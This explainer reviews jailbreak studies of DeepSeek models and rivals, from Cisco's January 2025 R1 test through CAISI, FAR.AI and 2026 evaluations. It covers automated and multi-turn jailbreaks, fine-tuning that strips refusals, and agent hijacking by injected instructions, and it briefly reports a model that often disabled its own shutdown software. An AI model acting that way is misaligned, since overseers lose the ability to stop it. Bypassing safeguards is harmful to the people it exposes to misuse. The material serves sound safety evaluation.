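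These results show that a DeepSeek reasoning model could be harder to jailbreak than its non-reasoning counterpart. They don't rule out that R1's original training weakened its safeguards, because DeepSeek may have added safety training to R1-0528, which came out two months after V3-0324.

### Which explanation fits best

Low spending is the weakest of the three hypotheses. It doesn't explain why the costly Llama 3.1 405B did almost as badly as R1, why much smaller models refused more often, or why R1 and V3 differed despite sharing the expensive part of their training.

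The evidence best fits the explanation that DeepSeek put little effort into making the model itself safe. R1's harmlessness training came late and was probably brief. DeepSeek's most effective protection was the filter around its own service, which cut R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks from 85.9% to 4.3% but wasn't included with the downloadable weights. Marjanović and colleagues call R1's weaknesses unsurprising because it hadn't had extensive safety training. Zhou and colleagues, two of whom worked at Cisco's research arm, also suggest that safety training was insufficient, and Cisco pointed to developers' priorities in later reports. These explanations are informed guesses rather than experimental results.

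Reasoning training may also have weakened the safeguards. DeepSeek made V3 with apparently similar methods for scoring safety, and V3 withstood jailbreaks far better than R1 in DeepSeek's test. My best guess is that R1's reasoning training created new ways for refusals to fail, and that DeepSeek did too little afterwards to fix them.

DeepSeek could probably settle much of this with models it already has. It saved three intermediate versions of R1 and published their scores on about 20 measures of ability, but no safety scores. It could run the jailbreak test on the version from just before the final round of training, and on a copy from the start of the last 400 steps if one exists, to see how much the safety training achieved. It could then extend that training and test again to see whether R1 had too little of it.

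## Press coverage and later tests of DeepSeek and its rivals

WIRED reported the January study on the day Cisco posted it, and Futurism, Fortune, Gizmodo, SecurityWeek and Techzine followed within days. They all reported the 100% figure correctly, but most were vague or mistaken about what it was a percentage of.

### How the press reported the score

The test used 50 harmful tasks, and the attack could reword each one repeatedly. In Fortune's *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, Dyos (2025) described it as 50 common "jailbreak" prompts, or trick questions, which sounds like a fixed list of well-known tricks, each tried once. Dyos also wrote that o1-preview gave harmful responses 26% of the time when asked jailbreak questions, but the study didn't measure how often any model complied with a single prompt.

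Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* similarly refers to "50 separate attacks", all successful. SecurityWeek came closest to the actual method, writing that Cisco had run an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on 50 prompts from HarmBench. The reporters were only partly to blame, since the post itself called the tasks "prompts".

Most of the headlines were about DeepSeek alone, although the same attack succeeded on 96% of the tasks against Llama 3.1. Tangermann wrote in Futurism that Meta's model had "flunked almost as badly", and Gizmodo, Techzine and TechRadar also gave Llama's score. SecurityWeek gave only a range for the models between o1-preview and R1, without identifying the one that scored 96%. Dyos gave no rival's score except o1-preview's, the lowest of the six. The focus on DeepSeek is understandable because it was the big story that week, but anyone who saw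 only R1's 100% and o1-preview's 26% would have thought R1 was far worse than every other leading model.

Some outlets also made the researchers' explanation sound firmer than it was. Techzine wrote that the researchers thought R1's training had undermined DeepSeek-V3's safeguards. The researchers' post doesn't mention those safeguards, and DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model, not from V3 itself. Gizmodo thought it fair to criticise DeepSeek for having safety guidelines that dodged political questions and didn't protect against harmful material. But R1 refused most harmful requests when people asked directly.

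The errors got worse in accounts further from the source. TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking* left out Llama and named Microsoft among the rivals, though the researchers hadn't tested a Microsoft model. Wccftech credited the 50 tests to a different company, Adversa AI. A State of Tennessee security assessment that recommends blocking every known DeepSeek model gives GPT-4o's attack success rate as 14%. The correct figure was 86%, so the assessment shows a gap of 86 percentage points between R1 and GPT-4o instead of 14.

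### Cisco's argument and its commercial interest

DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice-president responsible for AI products, told WIRED that the result "tells you that there's a trade-off". TweakTown quotes him as saying that R1 might have been cheaper to build, but that the investment had perhaps not gone into safety and security. The post instead suggested that the training methods themselves had made the model less safe. Sampath's explanation fits the later evidence better, but one cheap model's score can't show a trade-off between cost and safety.

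Alex Polyakov, the chief executive of Adversa AI, told WIRED that "every model can be broken" with enough effort, as Tangermann reports. Adversa AI had tried its own jailbreaks on R1, and Polyakov said that all of them had worked, including many that had been public for years. If he is right that every model can be broken, a useful comparison would measure how much effort each one takes, but the January researchers didn't report how many attempts they needed.

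DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Fortune asked for comment. It published its own safety results for R1 that September.

Cisco had a commercial reason to publicise the problem. The method in its post resembled that of its AI Defense product, and readers who followed the post's advice to use third-party guardrails were potential customers. One commenter complained that guardrails were a simple fix the evaluation had ignored, and asked for a section on limitations next time.

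This interest gave Cisco a reason to prefer alarming results and to publish them while DeepSeek was in the news. It gave Cisco much less reason to favour Llama or GPT-4o over R1, since businesses using those models might buy guardrails too. The advice was reasonable, given how much DeepSeek's own filter reduced R1's unsafe replies.

Adversa AI, Kela and Enkrypt AI, which also sell security services, published similar findings that week. Meyer (2025) covered Kela's report in *China’s DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation and can be tricked into*. Enkrypt got past R1's safeguards in 45% of its tests, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek 'highly vulnerable' to generating harmful content, study reveals*, and its chief executive also recommended guardrails.

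### Do refusals matter in a model anyone can alter?

Several commenters under the post objected that R1's refusals hardly mattered because anyone could download the model and run it as they liked. One wrote that DeepSeek, like Llama, "has no jail to break".

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published better evidence for this objection three days after Cisco's post. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, could remove a model's refusals. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and one of the smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost all of the harmful requests, and none scored above 6% on a measure of how harmful their replies were. Afterwards they refused very few, and all scored above 80%.

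If refusals are this easy to remove, a criminal who can fine-tune R1 has little reason to care how well it resists jailbreaks. Murphy and colleagues conclude that evaluators should assume a fine-tunable model will help with any request to the best of its ability. This also applies to closed models, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune some of theirs. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, but these companies could at least filter their models' replies. Murphy and colleagues say a simple filter would have stopped the attacks they used.

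The objection is weaker for businesses, many of which deploy these models unaltered. Techzine pointed out that organisations could run R1 on their own computers or buy access from a Western provider, but would need to add guardrails or find a provider that had done so. Someone trying to misuse a company's chatbot usually can't retrain the model behind it, so they have to get past whatever refusals and filters it has. Usage figures suggest that hosted access is common. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hosted models.

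People can also alter an open-weight model to make it safer. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats.

Murphy and colleagues also tried about a dozen jailbreaks on the full R1 and the other models. They found R1 "somewhat less robust" overall, a milder verdict than Cisco's, and the differences between models varied a lot by jailbreak.

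### Later tests of DeepSeek's models

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a comparison of DeepSeek and American models. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1 against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

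CAISI's result suggests that a more ordinary attack would also have beaten the original R1, which the January study left open. NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so the original R1 was presumably no more secure. The same technique rarely worked on the American models.

The comparison may still have favoured the American models. Ticong reports that CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the developers' services, which would mean that DeepSeek's filter wasn't applied. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4, so CAISI must have tested those through a service, possibly with filters in place. The 94% is therefore a good guide to how R1-0528 behaves when a business downloads it and adds no safeguards, but it doesn't show how DeepSeek's own service would have done.

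CAISI also tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as reading and sending email. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. These attacks harm the agent's user, so a criminal's ability to retrain a private copy of the model is irrelevant.

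The government had an interest in the outcome too. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". That interest is a reason to read the comparison carefully, but R1 was also much easier to jailbreak than the American models in DeepSeek's own tests.

In November 2025, Cisco published a broader test of open-weight models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley et al., 2025). In the single-turn tests, the researchers sent each of eight models 1,024 harmful or manipulative prompts, with no follow-up. In the multi-turn tests, an automated attacker continued the conversation, usually for five to ten turns, adapting to each reply.

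| Model | Single-turn attack success rate | Multi-turn attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% |

DeepSeek did badly but was no longer the worst, as multi-turn attacks succeeded more often against three other models, one French, one American and one Chinese. The order of the top four is fairly uncertain. Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations "across all models", and if that is the total for all eight, each model had only about 62. DeepSeek's rate would then have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, which is larger than its gaps with Llama and Qwen. The scoring is also a weakness, because GPT-3.5 Turbo,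 an old model by then, both ran the multi-turn attacks and judged whether they had worked.

Chang and colleagues attribute the results to developers' priorities rather than training methods. They infer that companies such as Meta and Alibaba focused on what their models could do and left safety to whoever deployed them, while Google put more work into safety. They base this partly on the companies' technical reports, and count DeepSeek among the companies whose reports didn't acknowledge safety or security. But the DeepSeek report they cite covers V3 and dates from 2024, and by November 2025 the company had published a detailed safety report on R1. The paper again recommends third-party guardrails, and its disclaimer says that the findings are partly meant to show the value of professional AI security products.

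DeepSeek's models later got much better at refusing plain harmful requests, but their refusals don't seem to have become much harder to get around. R1 had complied with a quarter or more of such requests in earlier tests. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every plain harmful request in FAR.AI's tests, but that its safeguards failed 98% to 100% of the time under attack. FAR.AI used DeepSeek's own API, so any filter the company had there didn't stop the attacks.

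DeepSeek commissioned the most recent test, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which was published in November and covers a later version of the same model. DeepSeek had no say in the tests or the findings, and the two organisations agreed the fee in advance. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Adding guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points. Concordia AI found this version substantially safer than the one from April, but it still broke safety rules much more often without guardrails than with them. As with R1, people who download the model lack much of this protection.

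Two other evaluations from 2026 don't include jailbreak rates. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers only capability and cost. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the Chinese group Fangcun AI tested V4.1 Flash as an agent. The model was safer than earlier V4 models in several tests, but it often disabled software meant to shut it down.

### Cisco's test of closed models

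In May 2026 Cisco published results for 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Cisco sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The multi-turn success rates ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%, so keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. The table gives seven of the 15 results.

| Model | Single-turn attack success rate | Multi-turn attack success rate |
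|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The single-turn and multi-turn tests ranked the models very differently. Grok with reasoning off and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had almost the same single-turn rate, but Grok had the highest multi-turn rate of all 15 models and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest.

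Cisco therefore warns against relying on single-turn benchmarks such as HarmBench. The January post used HarmBench's tasks without that warning. The attack it described was more persistent than a plain single-turn test, but the post doesn't mention any test in which the attacker built up to a request over a conversation.

The 2026 study, which has different authors, also reports margins of error, and the January post doesn't. For a success rate $p$ measured over $n$ attempts, Cisco calculates the approximate 95% margin as

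$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 2,006 prompts per model, the largest single-turn margin of error is 2.11 percentage points. The same formula gives almost 10 points for GPT-4o's 86% in January, because the researchers tested only 50 tasks. For R1's 100%, it gives a margin of zero, which is plainly wrong, so a 100% result needs a different method.

Cisco was also more careful about causes in 2026, though not consistently. It ran the same test on Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and off, changing nothing else, and the model's multi-turn rate was 44.83 points lower with reasoning on. This is much better evidence about reasoning than anything in the January study, whose post offered an explanation without a controlled comparison of this kind. Cisco still describes its 2026 approach as "comparative rather than causal", and in some places it writes only that the setting "is associated with"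 the fall. In others it treats the setting as the cause, writing that the result shows such settings "can dominate safety outcomes".

Rates from different attacks and test sets can't be compared directly. R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests in CAISI's test, but jailbreaks succeeded against it only 39.6% of the time in the FlagEval tests. V3.1's single-turn rate of 18.07% also doesn't show that DeepSeek had fixed most of R1's problems, because the January attack could try each task many times. If each attempt had an independent 18.07% chance of working, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 98% of the time.

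Even Cisco's two multi-turn studies calculate their rates differently. Cisco counted whole conversations in the 2025 paper and individual attacks in the 2026 study, which had nearly five attacks per conversation. V3.1's rate of 79.65%, which is between those of Gemini 3 Pro and Grok with reasoning off, therefore doesn't show that V3.1 was easier to jailbreak than Gemini or harder than Grok.
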